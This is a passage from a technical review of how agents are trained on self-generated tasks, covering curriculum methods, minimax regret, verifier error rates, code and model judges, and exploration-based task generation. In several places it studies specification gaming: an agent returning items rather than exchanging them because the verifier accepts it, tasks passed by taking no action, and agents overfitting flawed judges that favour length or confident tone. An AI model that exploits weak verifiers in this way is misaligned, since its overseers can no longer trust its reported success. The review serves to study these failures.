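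Their own method, Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. The underlying curriculum keeps a store of tasks on which the agent appears to fall furthest short of what is possible, and trains on those. SAMPLR then adds a correction at every step:

1. It takes the agent's history so far and computes how probable each hidden fact is, with the true distribution as the prior.
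2. It draws the hidden facts afresh from those probabilities and puts a second copy of the simulator into the resulting state.
3. It applies the agent's action in this copy and records the reward and the next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a *fictitious transition*.
4. It trains the agent on the fictitious transition, while the real episode continues on the road the curriculum chose.

Suppose the curriculum makes half the roads icy. When the car picks its speed, it has seen no sign of ice, so SAMPLR draws ice 5% of the time. Driving fast therefore earns an average of 7 in the training data, as it would in reality. Once the car starts to slide, its history shows that the road is icy, so SAMPLR draws ice, matching the actual road. The car thus gets plenty of practice controlling skids without learning to treat them as common.

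In their experiment, the ice also varied from tile to tile, and the car had to infer how icy the whole track was. The prior for the share of icy tiles was a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with a mean of about 6%. If four of the first ten tiles were icy, the updated distribution would be Beta(5, 21), with a mean of 19%, and SAMPLR would redraw the tiles ahead from it.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the resulting policy is close to the best possible given the agent's information in every situation, including rare ones. Ordinary training on the true mix of tasks optimizes only average performance, which can be good even if the agent neglects rare situations.

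### What the experiments found

One experiment tested naive grounding. The agent had to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct in each game, and the agent wasn't told which. The apple was correct 70% of the time and earned a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana earned 10, so the best policy was to always choose the banana, which averaged 3.0 against 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

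Agents trained on randomly drawn games levelled off at an average of about 1.0, partly because they struggled with the longer sequences of rooms. A curriculum that controlled both the rooms and which fruit was correct did worse. Apples are the better choice only if they are correct in more than 10/13 of games (about 77%), and the curriculum kept raising and lowering that share, so the agent never settled on a fruit. When the share was fixed at 70% and the curriculum controlled only the rooms, the agent learned to choose the banana whenever it got through the rooms, and it got through more of them. SAMPLR would have done exactly the same here, because which fruit was correct affected nothing before the final reward.

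In the second experiment, a simulated car drove on Formula 1 tracks where some tiles had invisible ice, on which it could neither brake nor accelerate. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. Scores are higher when the car covers more of the track in less time, and the margins are standard errors.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Regret-based curriculum | Same curriculum, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
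|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mix (about 6% on average) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

On the true mix, the two grounded methods did equally well and the uncorrected curriculum did worst. SAMPLR had an advantage on icier tracks, where the extra practice helped. An agent whose users' tasks resemble the true mix would have gained nothing from using SAMPLR instead of the simpler grounded method.

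The uncorrected curriculum failed by showing the agents less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues had worried about the opposite, that a curriculum would show them too much ice and produce a timid driver. They think this happened because dry tracks allow much higher scores, so agents can fall short by more points on them. Even people who had studied the problem closely could not be sure beforehand which way a curriculum would shift the mix of tasks.

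SAMPLR assumes that the developer can reset the simulator to an exact state and knows the true distribution of the hidden facts. In the car experiment, the second simulator was a perfect model of the first, so the results show the effect of the correction without the errors a learned model would add. A shop agent's database is easy to copy and reset, but a simulated customer is harder because the system would have to change what the customer privately wants without contradicting anything the customer has already said.

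Knowing the true distribution is the harder requirement for an agent that trains only on its own tasks, because it is part of the unknown $p_{\text{target}}$. But the developer only needs to know how often each hidden fact holds, not how often each kind of request occurs, and Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating this from samples. If 5% of customers who write "cancel my order" mean the older order, a hundred logged conversations would give an estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is usually enough to tell whether the shop is above or below the 10% switching point.

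### When nobody knows the users' mix

A developer with no logs still has to train on some mix. One option is to draw every situation equally often, but Jiang points out in his thesis that randomising over a large space of environments also rests on arbitrary assumptions about the distribution. When a relevant fact stays hidden, no method does well for every mix. Suppose there are two groups of drivers, one with 5% ice and one with 50%, and a single policy for both that drives fast with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the policy averages at least 2.7 points less than the best policy for at least one of the groups. The available guarantees therefore concern the worst case, or assume that more information arrives later.

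**Minimax regret.** The regret of a policy in a situation is the best achievable reward there minus the reward the policy gets. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{z}\,\Big(\max_{\pi'}V_z(\pi')-V_z(\pi)\Big)$$

The two-solver method of Dennis and colleagues, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), aims at this policy. They prove that the main solver learns it if training reaches an equilibrium where the generator and the second solver could not jointly increase the regret further. They do not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that learning among several agents may not converge. On two hard mazes designed by people, PAIRED's solvers reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, while solvers trained on randomly placed walls never reached it.

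In the icy-road example, minimax regret limits the worst-case regret but can lower the average result. Driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 6, and driving fast on ice has a regret of 54. The minimax-regret policy drives fast one time in ten, which makes the expected regret 5.4 on either surface. The matching generator makes 10% of roads icy, the point at which neither speed is better. For drivers with 5% ice, the policy keeps its guarantee but averages 4.3, more than a third less than the 7 they would get by always driving fast.

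Dennis and colleagues give a similar case with five possible environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. If the developer must pick one of the six, minimax regret selects the policy that always scores 75, even though the others average 80 when the environments are equally likely. That choice is sensible if a score of 0 means disaster.

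The guarantee is much stronger if one policy can do well everywhere. Dennis and colleagues prove that if successes and failures are far enough apart in reward (as 1 and 0 are), and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does so too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this to averages. In their setting the policy observes the situation, so a single policy can have zero regret everywhere. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum then has regret of at most $\epsilon$ in each situation, and so at most $\epsilon$ on average under *any* mix of users' tasks. The corner-running mouse would not come close to this optimum, because the generator would place the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse has high regret.

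This result is close to the guarantee a developer wants, but it requires three conditions. The generator must be able to produce every situation users bring, the rewards must be correct even in rare situations, and the agent must be able to tell which situation it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a weaker bound for cases where the agent cannot tell. They also found that existing regret-based methods, though better than random sampling, still sometimes trained agents to pursue the wrong goal. A shop agent is unlikely to meet all three conditions if the model writes its own verifiers and customers make vague requests.

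Hidden facts can also lead a regret-maximising generator to produce only tasks the agent can't learn from. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms. The reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the agent can only guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes, the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret is at most 0.9. The generator therefore chooses only the two T-mazes, even though the agent could have learned to solve the ordinary ones. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but performance on the ordinary mazes may stay poor. In the shop example, the generator could likewise fill training with unanswerable requests.

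Beukman and colleagues propose freezing the agent's behaviour in the situations the generator has settled on, removing those situations from the generator's choices, and repeating the game on the rest. Each round keeps the earlier guarantee and never worsens the worst case among the remaining situations. Their method clearly outperformed the standard one in tests where much of the regret was unavoidable. They acknowledge that continuing until every situation has been covered is infeasible in practice. The refined policy still has no guarantee of average performance for a particular user.

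*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies the minimax-regret rule to language models, with a "creator" that produces prompts for a solver. Under mild assumptions, the worst-case guarantee holds at an equilibrium that may be only local, where neither side could improve by making a small change. Since nobody knows the best possible answer to a new prompt, the method estimates regret from differences in reward between the solver's own answers. This estimate can miss what the solver has never managed to do, because if all its answers to a prompt are equally poor, their rewards don't differ, even if a much better answer is possible.

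Some theoretical methods don't require guessing users' tasks in advance. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. During exploration, the agent acts without any reward and records what happens. During planning, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from its records alone. For each state, the algorithm trains a set of policies only to reach that state, then collects data by running these policies at random. It uses the data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, and an ordinary planner can use those estimates with any reward function. The algorithm can ignore states that no policy can reach with appreciable probability, because they hardly affect any score.

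With high probability, this yields a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for every reward function supplied afterwards. The number of exploratory episodes grows as $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ for small $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the factor $S^2$. With a known reward the factor is only $S$, so preparing for every possible reward takes about $S$ times as many episodes.

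Because the guarantee covers each reward function separately, it also covers any average of them. However, it assumes a finite, fully observable environment and a planner that is given the true reward function. A customer's message would first have to be turned into a reward function, which is the problem that self-made verifiers are meant to solve. There are also too many states to treat separately, since a database of just twenty orders, each with one of five statuses, has about 95 trillion. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) removes the need to do so by extending the two phases to environments that a fixed list of features describes linearly, but a shop whose customers write in plain English is not such an environment.

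In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask only for a good starting point from which the agent can adapt to a reward it learns later. They analyse methods that teach an agent a set of distinct behaviours, or skills, without rewards. These methods maximise the mutual information between skills and states, which is high when the states an agent visits reveal which skill it is using.

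Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average of the states these skills visit is the best starting point against the least favourable reward. "Best" here means the smallest sum of the regret that remains after adaptation and the distance the agent moves from its starting point. They assume that the agent adapts in one exact step, directly on the distribution of visited states. They call this idealised, since a real agent would have to explore further and adjust its weights.

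An agent that picks the most suitable of its learned skills for each new request will often do worse than it could. Under a regularity condition, the methods learn at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten skills but up to about a million such policies.

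The best starting point for the least favourable reward also may not be a good one for the rewards users actually have. Eysenbach and colleagues contrast their skill-learning approach with meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly and usually measures its average performance on new tasks. Meta-learning can aim at an average because it assumes access to a distribution of training tasks, whereas skill learning has no information about future tasks.

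## Whether a generated task is valid and its reward is right

A *valid* task is feasible, fully specified and correctly checked. It is feasible if some sequence of actions would complete it, and fully specified if the agent can find out everything it needs from the instruction, the tools or the customer. It is correctly checked if the verifier gives a reward of 1 to attempts that carry out the instruction and 0 to the rest. Zhou and colleagues give examples of shop tasks that break each condition. An instruction to return order #W000001 isn't feasible if no such order exists. "Help me return one of my latest orders" isn't fully specified if the verifier accepts only one particular order. A verifier is wrong if it gives a 1 to an agent that returned an item when the customer wanted to exchange it.

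Some of these faults only waste attempts, while others train the agent to do the wrong thing. A short calculation separates the two.

### How wrong rewards enter the update

Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a failed attempt, and $b$ the probability that it rejects a successful one. If the agent truly succeeds with probability $V$, the reward it can expect is

$$\hat V=a(1-V)+(1-b)V=a+(1-a-b)\,V$$

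If $a$ and $b$ are constant, only $V$ changes with the agent's weights, so the gradient of the proxy reward is $(1-a-b)$ times the gradient of true success. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, the gradient gets shorter but keeps its direction. When $a+b$ equals 1, the gradient vanishes. This happens, for example, when a verifier accepts four in five attempts regardless of whether they succeeded, which gives $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$. When $a+b$ is above 1, the gradient reverses direction and training makes the agent worse.

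Suppose the agent truly succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and the verifier rewards 10% of failed attempts ($a=0.1$) and rejects 30% of successful ones ($b=0.3$). The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25, the same as with a perfect verifier. If two of eight attempts get a reward, GRPO computes the same advantages as in the skateboard example, +1.73 and −0.58. But because the verifier mislabels some attempts, a truly successful attempt now gets an average advantage of only +1.04, and a failed one gets −0.35. The gap between them is 60% of what it was with a perfect verifier. Since the updates are about as noisy as before, the agent needs roughly 2.8 times as many attempts ($1/0.6^2$) to find the right update direction as reliably.

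Verifier error rates that differ between tasks also affect how much the agent learns from each kind of task. If verifiers are wrong more often on requests with several changes than on single returns, the gradients from requests with several changes shrink more, and the agent learns mostly from single returns even if both kinds are equally common.

On an impossible task, $V$ is zero whatever the agent does. If the verifier rejects every attempt, the task has no effect on a GRPO update and only wastes the compute for eight rollouts. A verifier that accepts a tenth of failures at random is more harmful, because it rewards at least one of the eight attempts in 57% of groups, and the update then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever the rewarded attempts did. These effects cancel out on average, but they add noise to every batch.

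Ambiguous tasks are harder to detect. If the agent can only guess which of two orders a customer means, its rewards resemble the coin flips that Yang and colleagues tested, so the task appears to be of medium difficulty.

The formula fails when the verifier's errors depend on how the agent fails. Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item. The agent makes the exchange in 30% of attempts, returns the item instead in 5%, and fails in some other way in the remaining 65%. The verifier checks only that the item is on its way back to the shop, so it always accepts the return. It rejects the other failures and, because of an unrelated bug, a tenth of the proper exchanges. It therefore accepts 5 of every 70 failed attempts, which makes $a$ about 0.07 and $b$ 0.1. Their sum is 0.17, far below 1, but an agent that always returned the item would score 1.0, while one that always made the exchange would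 score 0.9. If training leads to the first policy, $a$ rises to 1 and true success falls to zero. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier's error rate measured before training will stay the same.

The training algorithm also affects which reward errors matter. In most of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the agent only to imitate attempts that got a reward of 1. With that method, a false negative discards a good attempt, and a false positive trains the agent to copy a bad one. Under GRPO, a false negative in a group of attempts with mixed rewards also pushes the agent away from correct behaviour.

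### Checking tasks with code

The skateboard task comes with a verifier, an example solution and three near misses, a format Zhou and colleagues call Code-as-Task. The example solution is a series of tool calls that the verifier must accept, which tests whether the task can be done. The near misses, or failure cases, test whether the verifier is strict enough.

The researchers compared the full format with simpler ones to find out what each part contributes. For each variant, one of them read 50 rollouts by Llama-3.1-8B in the shop and compared the reward with what the agent had done. The work took eight hours.

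| What the generator writes | Which tasks the program keeps | Share kept | Main fault in the labelled rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator) | All of them | – | Ambiguous or impossible tasks |
| Instruction and verifier | Those whose verifier runs | 47.7% | Verifiers that no attempt can satisfy |
| The same, plus an example solution | Those whose solution passes | 9.5% | Verifiers that accept failed attempts |
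| The same, plus failure cases | Those whose failure cases also fail | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary information |

Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, as intended, but it also increased false positives through a selection effect. A verifier that accepts anything will accept even a nonsensical example solution, so lenient verifiers always pass the filter, while most of the strict ones don't.

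The published rates are consistent with a large effect of this kind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenth of the runnable verifiers accept everything and 11% of the strict ones come with a working solution. About 20% of runnable tasks then pass the filter, close to the ratio of 9.5 to 47.7. Half of these have a worthless verifier, compared with a tenth before filtering, so a sensible test can leave a worse set of tasks. Adding a failure case that the verifier must reject removes all the tasks with worthless verifiers. About 10% of runnable tasks remain, close to the ratio of 5.2 to 47.7. This example applies both filters to the same tasks, whereas the real variants used separately generated ones.

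With failure cases included, the labelled sample of 50 rollouts contained no false positives. The true rate could still be above zero, since a rate of almost 6% would produce no false positives in a sample this size about one time in twenty. The rollouts also came from the model before training, when it had not yet been rewarded for shortcuts. Three near misses rule out only the mistakes the generator included in them.

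People also write lenient checks. In the airline part of Tau-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could pass 40% of the tasks by taking no action, and they removed these tasks from their experiments. Taking no action is sometimes correct, such as when the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants, but you can't tell an agent that correctly refused from one that gave up by checking only the database.

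Many false negatives remained even with the full format, mostly because of incomplete instructions such as the one about "one of my latest orders". Code can't easily catch these, because the program runs the verifier, the solution and the failure cases but doesn't test the instruction. The generator writes a specific order number into the solution, which passes whether or not the customer's message identifies the order. The researchers also deleted order numbers from the finished instructions, so that the agent would have to look them up after finding the customer's account. This makes the tasks more realistic but may have made some of them ambiguous. The researchers leave detecting incomplete instructions as an open problem.

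Strict filtering also takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 5.2%, producing 800 tasks takes about 15,000 attempts. For the shop, generating tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 24 hours for the rollouts and three for training.

The filter can also change the mix of tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the length of its example solution. Filtering narrowed the range of difficulties when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the tasks, but left it about the same when the 70-billion-parameter version wrote them. They conclude that the filter removes only the poor tasks typical of weak models. But a weak model might write poor tasks mainly when it attempts complicated ones. If each call in a solution is right with probability 0.8, a one-call solution works 80% of the time and a five-call solution only 33%. With a probability of 0.98, they work 98% and 90% of the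 time. A filter could thus remove a weak generator's long tasks and leave a strong generator's mix nearly intact, although the published result doesn't show which difficulties disappeared. Filtering would then improve the rewards but increase the task mismatch for users who want several changes at once.

Zhou and colleagues compared training on generated tasks with training on tasks they had inspected themselves, in an environment where the agent uses tools to do calculations. Each set had 800 tasks, and the training settings were identical. The inspected tasks produced a better agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining false negatives, but the inspected tasks were also based on handwritten examples that resembled the test tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which between a quarter and a half of the model's 16 attempts agreed. Similarity to the test tasks and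 difficulty could therefore explain part of the gap.

### When a language model gives the score

Code can check whether an order has the right status, but it can't easily check whether an explanation was helpful. AgentEvolver relies on a judge instead. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, this was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger model than the agents in training, which had 7 and 14 billion parameters. It follows two scoring principles:

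- An attempt gets zero if it contains irrelevant, invented or repeated steps without a clear justification.
- Other attempts get a graded score, in a high range if the solution is correct and a low range if not. The exact score depends on efficiency and on errors along the way.

The judge also gets a reference solution. AgentEvolver explores the environment before it writes a task, so it can extract a solution from what it found, even for tasks the agent can't yet do. It runs this solution in the environment and discards the task if the solution fails. The judge then checks whether each essential step of the reference, or an equivalent one, appears in the attempt. This is easier than deciding without a reference whether a long series of actions completed the task.

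Zhai and colleagues tested these additions one at a time. With a judge that had neither scoring principles nor reference solutions, the agent barely improved. Adding the principles improved it markedly, and then adding reference solutions brought it close to an agent trained on tasks written by people. The tasks were equally good throughout, so the difference came from the rewards.

Under the principles, the judge's score depends on more than whether the agent succeeds. An agent that completes a return but looks up the same order twice may get zero, which is a false negative by design. The reference can also be wrong even if it runs without errors, because its calls may not do what the instruction asks.

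Judges are also easy to mislead. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 pairs of responses, chosen so that length, formatting or a confident tone could draw the judge towards the worse response. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a rubric (a list of explicit criteria for the task) and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one.

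Accuracy below one half has the same effect as $a+b$ above 1. If a judge picks the better of two responses with probability $q$, and its pick gets a reward of 1 and the other response 0, the better response earns $2q-1$ more on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better response in 28% of the pairs that differed in formatting, so training on its choices would have favoured the worse responses. A rubric raised that figure to 74%. Ordinary responses are less misleading than these pairs, but training tends to push an agent towards whatever its judge overrates. An agent that trains only on its own tasks would also need a model to write the rubrics, and these carry the same risk of error as verifiers.

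### Scoring every step

A reward at the end of a rollout doesn't indicate which of twenty actions helped. Zhai and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen-Max, read each finished rollout and label every step good (+1) or bad (−1). They standardise these labels and the final outcome separately, then add them. The advantage of step $t$ is

$$A_t=\alpha\sum_{k=t}^{T}\hat r_k^{\,\text{attr}}+\hat r^{\,\text{out}}$$

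where $\hat r_k^{\,\text{attr}}$ is the standardised label of step $k$, $\hat r^{\,\text{out}}$ is the standardised outcome, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the labels. Because the labels add up over the remaining steps, even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect. In a ten-step rollout whose labels are all one unit above average, a weight of 0.10 adds 1 to the first step's advantage, about as much as a typical outcome. A weight of 0.30 adds 3.

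Zhai and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter agent with several weights and tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. After 20 training steps, the agent with a weight of 0.30 scored 45%, while a baseline trained on outcomes alone scored 28%. By the end of training, the 0.30 agent had fallen to 43%, the baseline had risen to 55%, and agents with weights of 0.10 and 0.20 scored about 59%. Choosing a weight from the results at 20 steps would therefore have selected the setting that ended worst. The researchers suggest that a large weight makes the agent fit the judge's labels instead of the task. The curves are consistent with this, though unstable training could produce a similar decline.

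Removing either signal lowered scores on both benchmarks, but which signal did better alone depended on the benchmark. On AppWorld, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored 54.6% with outcomes alone, 42.5% with step labels alone and 59.2% with both. On BFCL v3, which tests function calls over several turns, step labels alone did slightly better than outcomes alone, 63.4% against 60.3%, and both together reached 64.9%.

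The step labels depend on the outcome reward, because the judge sees the overall score before it labels the steps. In a failed attempt, the judge is prompted to mark a step as good only if it corrected or mitigated an error. If the outcome reward is a false negative, most of the correct steps will therefore probably be labeled bad too.

### Letting the solver vote

Running Python code or querying a database can reveal mistakes by the model that wrote a task. R-Zero has no such outside check and treats the majority answer among the solver's own attempts as correct.

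How well majority voting works depends on the kind of mistakes the solver makes. Suppose the solver answers a question nine times and gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, the most common answer is correct in 73% of cases. If it is right 40% of the time, that falls to 27%. But if its wrong answers are scattered, so that none comes up in more than 5% of attempts, a correct answer given 40% of the time will usually win. Voting is therefore more dependable when the solver makes arithmetic slips than when it repeats the same misconception.

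When the vote picks a wrong answer, every attempt at that task is scored against it. The correct answer gets 0 and the wrong answer that won the vote gets 1, so if there are only two competing answers, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and the gradient reverses. In the first example above, the average multiplier over many such questions is 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.47. In the second it is −0.47, so training makes the solver more confident in its mistake. A generator that keeps making its questions harder moves the solver from the first case towards the second.

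Training runs that depend on a model's own answers tend to stall early. Yu and colleagues tracked EasyRL, which trains a model repeatedly on answers it has labelled itself. Over three rounds, average mathematics scores rose from 37.1 to 40.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 50.6 for one with 7 billion. Later rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated label errors. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's score peaked after two rounds and then declined. However, G-Zero, which trains on preferences between responses and doesn't use voting, peaked at the same point in their comparison, so label errors may be only part of the explanation.

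Voting also works only when answers can match exactly. Two good letters of complaint are unlikely to be identical, so the usual alternative for open-ended tasks is a trained judge.

### Training the judge along with the agent

A judge that stays fixed while the agent improves may eventually fail to distinguish the agent's good attempts from its bad ones. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge together with an agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. In a preliminary test of three kinds of reward, a rule that looked for the reference answer word for word did worst. A fixed copy of the starting model did better as a judge, and a judge that shared the agent's weights, and so changed with it, did best.

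The full system uses one set of weights as a generator, a judge and a solver, and trains each role in turn. The generator writes a question with an answer, and the judge scores the pair several times. If the average score is too low, the system discards the question. Otherwise the solver attempts it, and the judge scores the attempts.

When Sun and colleagues ran their method without training the judge, the agent stopped improving in the third round. The generator had begun to write extremely hard or unsolvable questions, on which the judge's scores were close to random. The generator's reward was the entropy of those scores, which is highest when they are evenly split between 0 and 1, so these questions received a high reward. Training the judge reduced the problem and kept the agent improving for longer, but its progress still levelled off.

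The judge's reward is 1 when its score matches a reference score, but it is unclear where the reference scores come from. The method is described as storing the judge's own earlier scores for this comparison, but also as relying on rule-based verification. Matching its own earlier scores would make a judge more consistent but not more accurate. However, the judge did become more accurate from round to round in a separate test, which used questions from existing benchmarks, each paired with its true answer and a wrong one written by GPT-4o-mini. Some of that improvement may have come from the solver's training, since all three roles share weights.

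In the third round, Sun and colleagues also trained the judge on real questions with known answers, equal to 1% of the data used by Search-R1, an agent trained on such questions. This raised the solver's test accuracy above what it had reached with self-generated data alone. The researchers conclude that the judge's ability sets the limit for the whole system.

### Pairs whose order is known in advance

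Chu and colleagues built J-Zero, a system that tries to train a judge without relying on the judge's own scores. The judge learns from pairs of responses ranked by how the system produced them. It computes a score $J$ for each response, and training minimises $-\log\sigma(J^+-J^-)$, where $J^+$ is the score of the supposedly better response, $J^-$ is the score of the other, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as $J^+$ rises relative to $J^-$.

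There are two types of pair. In a *role-asymmetry pair*, the solver and the generator both answer a task the generator wrote. The solver's answer counts as better, because training has improved its answers while the generator has learned only to write difficult tasks. In a *subtask-amplification pair*, the generator splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the generator combines the answers. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

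To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge which response in each pair was better, presenting every pair in both orders and dropping ties. Its judgments agreed with 87.9% of the role-asymmetry pairs in the first round, but agreement later fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both roles answer poorly. For the amplification pairs, agreement was 21.1% in the first round and stayed below 50% until the fourth, then rose to 70–80%. Splitting a task apparently helped only after the solver had become competent at the parts.

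If the outside model was right, most of the amplification pairs used to train the judge were in the wrong order for three rounds. With equal numbers of each type of pair, only about 55% of all the pairs in the first round would have been in the correct order. But the outside model may be wrong, because combined answers are probably longer than direct ones, and length is one of the features that mislead judges.

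Training the judge nevertheless improved the results. J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while a version with a frozen judge improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off. The table gives average scores for a solver with 4 billion parameters.

| Judge's training | Benchmarks with checkable answers | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 52.7 | 16.4 |
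| Role-asymmetry pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Amplification pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The gain on checkable answers is small, but it can't come from flattering a judge. Amplification pairs alone worked better than role-asymmetry pairs alone, which is odd given how many amplification pairs were in the wrong order early on. The later, more reliable rounds may have made up for this, but correct ordering may not be the only thing that matters.

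J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the solver in these experiments. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop each run, which gave every method in the comparison some information about the target tasks.

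## How generated tasks are made to resemble real ones

A task can be feasible, fully specified and correctly checked, and still be something nobody would ask for. A generator with access to the shop's database might write, "Change the delivery address on every pending order that contains a prime number of items." A program can check the result exactly, and the agent would get some practice at finding orders, but a customer is unlikely to send that message. The generator may also never write the requests that customers send every day.

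An environment alone doesn't show what its users want. A database of past orders can show how often customers return things, but not how they phrase requests or which requests they tend to combine in one conversation. The methods supplement the language model's general knowledge of customers with anything from exploration of the environment to a supply of real tasks.

### Exploring before writing

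The least informed generators, such as the one in Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, work only from documentation. They might ask the agent to move a meeting with John to Friday when the calendar has no meeting with John. Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, found that such invented details were a common fault in tasks written without exploration.

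AutoPlay generates tasks for agents that operate phone and desktop apps by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. In the first stage, an explorer with no assigned task uses an app and tries to reach screens and functions it hasn't seen. After each session, another model writes a short summary of what happened, and the explorer receives these summaries in later sessions so that it can try something new. In the second stage, a generator receives the record of one session and one *task guideline*, a human-written description of a kind of task worth having. For example, one guideline describes tasks that create, edit or delete something in the app. The generator writes several tasks for each pair.

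The record shows the generator what the app contains and can do, but it isn't a solution to any of these tasks. For example, a session in which the explorer only opened the form for new events can lead to a task about scheduling a meeting.

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately. Each variant generated 5,000 tasks for Android apps. An agent built on GPT-4o attempted them, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the attempts that a GPT-4o judge accepted. The table gives the trained model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Before training, the model scored 19.5%. The number of accepted attempts, or demonstrations, is calculated from the completion rate.

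| What the generator works from | Tasks completed | Demonstrations, roughly | AndroidWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten app descriptions, opening screens and guidelines | 21.3% | 1,070 | 28.8% |
| A chain of short goals, each proposed and attempted in turn | 56.4% | 2,820 | 21.6% |
| Exploration records without guidelines | 43.5% | 2,180 | 26.7% |
| Exploration records and guidelines | 46.0% | 2,300 | 38.2% |

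Exploration more than doubled the share of tasks that the GPT-4o agent could complete, so the full method had twice as many demonstrations as the variant without exploration. The 9.4-point difference between them therefore reflects the number of demonstrations as well as their quality. Removing the guidelines hardly changed the number of demonstrations but lowered the score by 11.5 points, well beyond the reported margins of about three points, so the content of the tasks evidently mattered a great deal. The chained goals produced the most demonstrations but almost no improvement, which Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute to easier and less varied tasks.

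AutoPlay gets information about the target through its guidelines. People who knew what phone users do wrote the phone guidelines, and the apps were the benchmark's own. The desktop version seldom produced tasks that involved several apps at once, command-line scripts or web searches, although the environment allows all of these and the OSWorld benchmark includes them. Ramrakhya and colleagues think this is because their desktop guidelines weren't diverse enough.

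*CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also explores first but derives tasks from the exploration in the opposite way. It extracts a *concept pool*, a list of the things and actions mentioned in a description of the environment. At each step, the explorer receives the currently available actions, a few concepts drawn at random from the pool and a record of what it has already tried in that environment, and it favours untried actions. The random concepts are meant to direct different sessions towards different parts of the environment.

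Another model then reads up to 30 consecutive steps and looks for stretches that accomplish something. If the explorer logged in to a music service, listed the genres, filtered the artists and followed some of them, the model writes an instruction that asks for exactly that. A second agent attempts each task, and a judge discards those the agent can't complete. Under the default settings, only 62% of tasks passed this check in AppWorld and 17% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, even though the tasks describe actions the explorer had already taken.

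Finally, the system rewrites each surviving task several times, revealing more of the solution each time. "Cancel my order" might become "Find my latest order, check that it is still pending, and cancel it." The easier versions give a weak agent somewhere to start, but they sound less like real customer requests, because customers don't know which tools the agent has.

AutoPlay can combine things the explorer saw into a task the explorer never performed. CuES describes what the explorer did, so it can produce a task whose steps serve one purpose, such as returning a gift and using the refund to buy another, only if the explorer happens to take those steps in order without having that purpose. Developers can narrow CuES's concept pool with a written requirement or a few seed tasks, but it uses neither by default.

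### Writing down what users want

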